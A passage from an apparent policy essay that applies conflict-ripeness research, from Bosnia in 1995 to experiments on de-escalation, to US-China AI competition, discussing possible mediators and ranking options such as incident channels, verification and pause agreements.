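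Zartman's main example of limiting a party is Bosnia in 1995. He thought the war had not been ripe for settlement in the summer of 1994. In August 1995, a Croatian offensive pushed back the Serbs, and NATO then bombed Bosnian Serb positions. The Serbs' opponents were now advancing and had less reason to stop. Holbrooke told Alija Izetbegović, the Bosnian president, that his side had probably reached the limit of its conquests and that continuing would be "shooting craps with your nation's destiny." The parties reached an agreement that November.

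NATO could force the Serbs to recognise a stalemate because it was much stronger and they could not bomb its members' cities in return. Holbrooke also had negotiators ready and could press the side that was winning to accept a settlement. NATO's bombing was not enough by itself. Zartman credits both the bombing and the Croatian offensive, and it is impossible to tell from his account how much each contributed.

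No outsider has this kind of power over the United States and China. Washington puts pressure on Beijing as a rival that wants to stay ahead, so Beijing has good reason to resist. Severe pressure, such as sabotaging data centres, could also start a conflict between two nuclear powers. And no one is in a position like Holbrooke's to tell an American president that his country has gained as much as it can.

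Manipulators sometimes create a stalemate by helping the weaker side. The United States armed Israel during the 1973 war and Morocco in 1981 partly so they could keep fighting. The AI equivalent would be for Washington to help China catch up, which would reduce its own lead. Gan's model suggests that a pause would also be harder to monitor if the two countries were nearly equal.

### Who could mediate

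Outsiders can most realistically help by hosting talks, carrying messages and suggesting terms. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has urged the two countries to talk, but Washington shows little interest in a larger UN role. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the United States took part in a 2026 global dialogue on AI only at working level. Its representative, a White House adviser, spoke mainly about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes a stronger UN role unlikely while he is president.

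Singapore is a better candidate because it already brings experts together. The first Singapore Consensus, in 2025, drew on more than 100 specialists from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. As a small state that hosts technical discussions, Singapore threatens neither the United States nor China. But agreeing on research priorities is much easier than agreeing on limits, and Singapore could not make either government comply.

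The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan have more leverage, since their companies supply essential chips or chipmaking equipment. But that leverage makes them poor mediators, because both rivals want something from them, and all three also rely heavily on American protection. The unofficial experts may do more good than any single country. They could pass ideas between the governments, much as the chain of go-betweens did in Northern Ireland, if each had access to officials at home.

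### Removing obstacles or adding pressure

Most evidence on ripening comes from individual wars, but Coleman (2000), in *Fostering Ripeness in Seemingly Intractable Conflict*, tested it in an experiment. Coleman defined ripeness as a person's commitment to turning an escalating conflict toward de-escalation. The experiment compared four ways of increasing that commitment, which differed in whether they added a reason to change or removed resistance to it, and in whether they dealt with the process or the outcome. The examples below apply these distinctions to AI and are not Coleman's.

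| | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Removes resistance | A private meeting that neither side has to announce | A guarantee that an agreement would leave ordinary commercial AI alone |
| Adds a reason to change | A deadline for talks | Access to chips in return for limits |

In Coleman's study, interventions that removed resistance through the process were more effective than those that used the outcome to drive change. This favours discreet contacts over threats and rewards. But the two groups differed both in whether they focused on process or outcome and in whether they removed resistance or drove change, so this comparison alone cannot show which difference mattered more. Coleman also measured individuals' commitment to peace, which is different from a government's belief that it cannot win, and a government may be unable to act on a change in one negotiator's views.

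In *Reaching for ripeness*, Barkat (2018) placed people in simulated conflicts over resources or identity and tested how two unilateral gestures, an apology and economic aid, affected attitudes such as empathy, distrust and anger. Both gestures helped in the identity conflict. In the resource conflict, an apology improved five of the six attitudes that stood in the way of peace, and aid did no better.

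The AI rivalry involves both resources and status, and neither president is likely to apologise for competing. Washington could instead make a gesture that also serves American interests. Brundage and Werner suggest paying to repair flaws in widely used free software, and the Center for American Progress proposes publishing research on controlling AI even if China does not reciprocate. Barkat's results suggest that such gestures might soften attitudes, but governments have more reason than experimental subjects to suspect a trick.

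### Ranking the options

The order below is a judgement that favours measures with low risks and benefits that do not depend on a ripe moment.

| Option | What it needs | Main risk | Value if ripeness never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define incidents and use the official channel | Named staff, agreed thresholds and reports from companies | A late or misleading warning damages trust | High, because accidents can happen anyway |
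| 2. Continue unofficial dialogues | Modest funding and access to officials | Participants mistake their own agreement for their governments' | Moderate, because they reduce misunderstanding |
| 3. Develop and jointly test verification | Money, engineers and one or two years | Inspectors learn secrets | Moderate, because each country could use it to check its own companies |
| 4. Build shared evidence about danger and the limits of a lead | Experts whom both governments trust | Warnings seem self-serving or encourage a rival to copy the ability | Moderate, because the evidence also improves safety at home |
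| 5. Agree in advance to pause | A presidential promise, a clear threshold and working verification | A false alarm or a broken promise | Low |
| 6. Use pressure to create a stalemate | The power to hurt a rival without suffering badly in return | Hardening, retaliation or war | Low for negotiation, though it may help one side stay ahead |

The first two options cost little and can go ahead while both governments still expect to win. Verification comes third because it is more expensive and exposes more information. But anyone who expects a ripe moment within two years should put it first, because engineers could not build the equipment in time if they started after a crisis.
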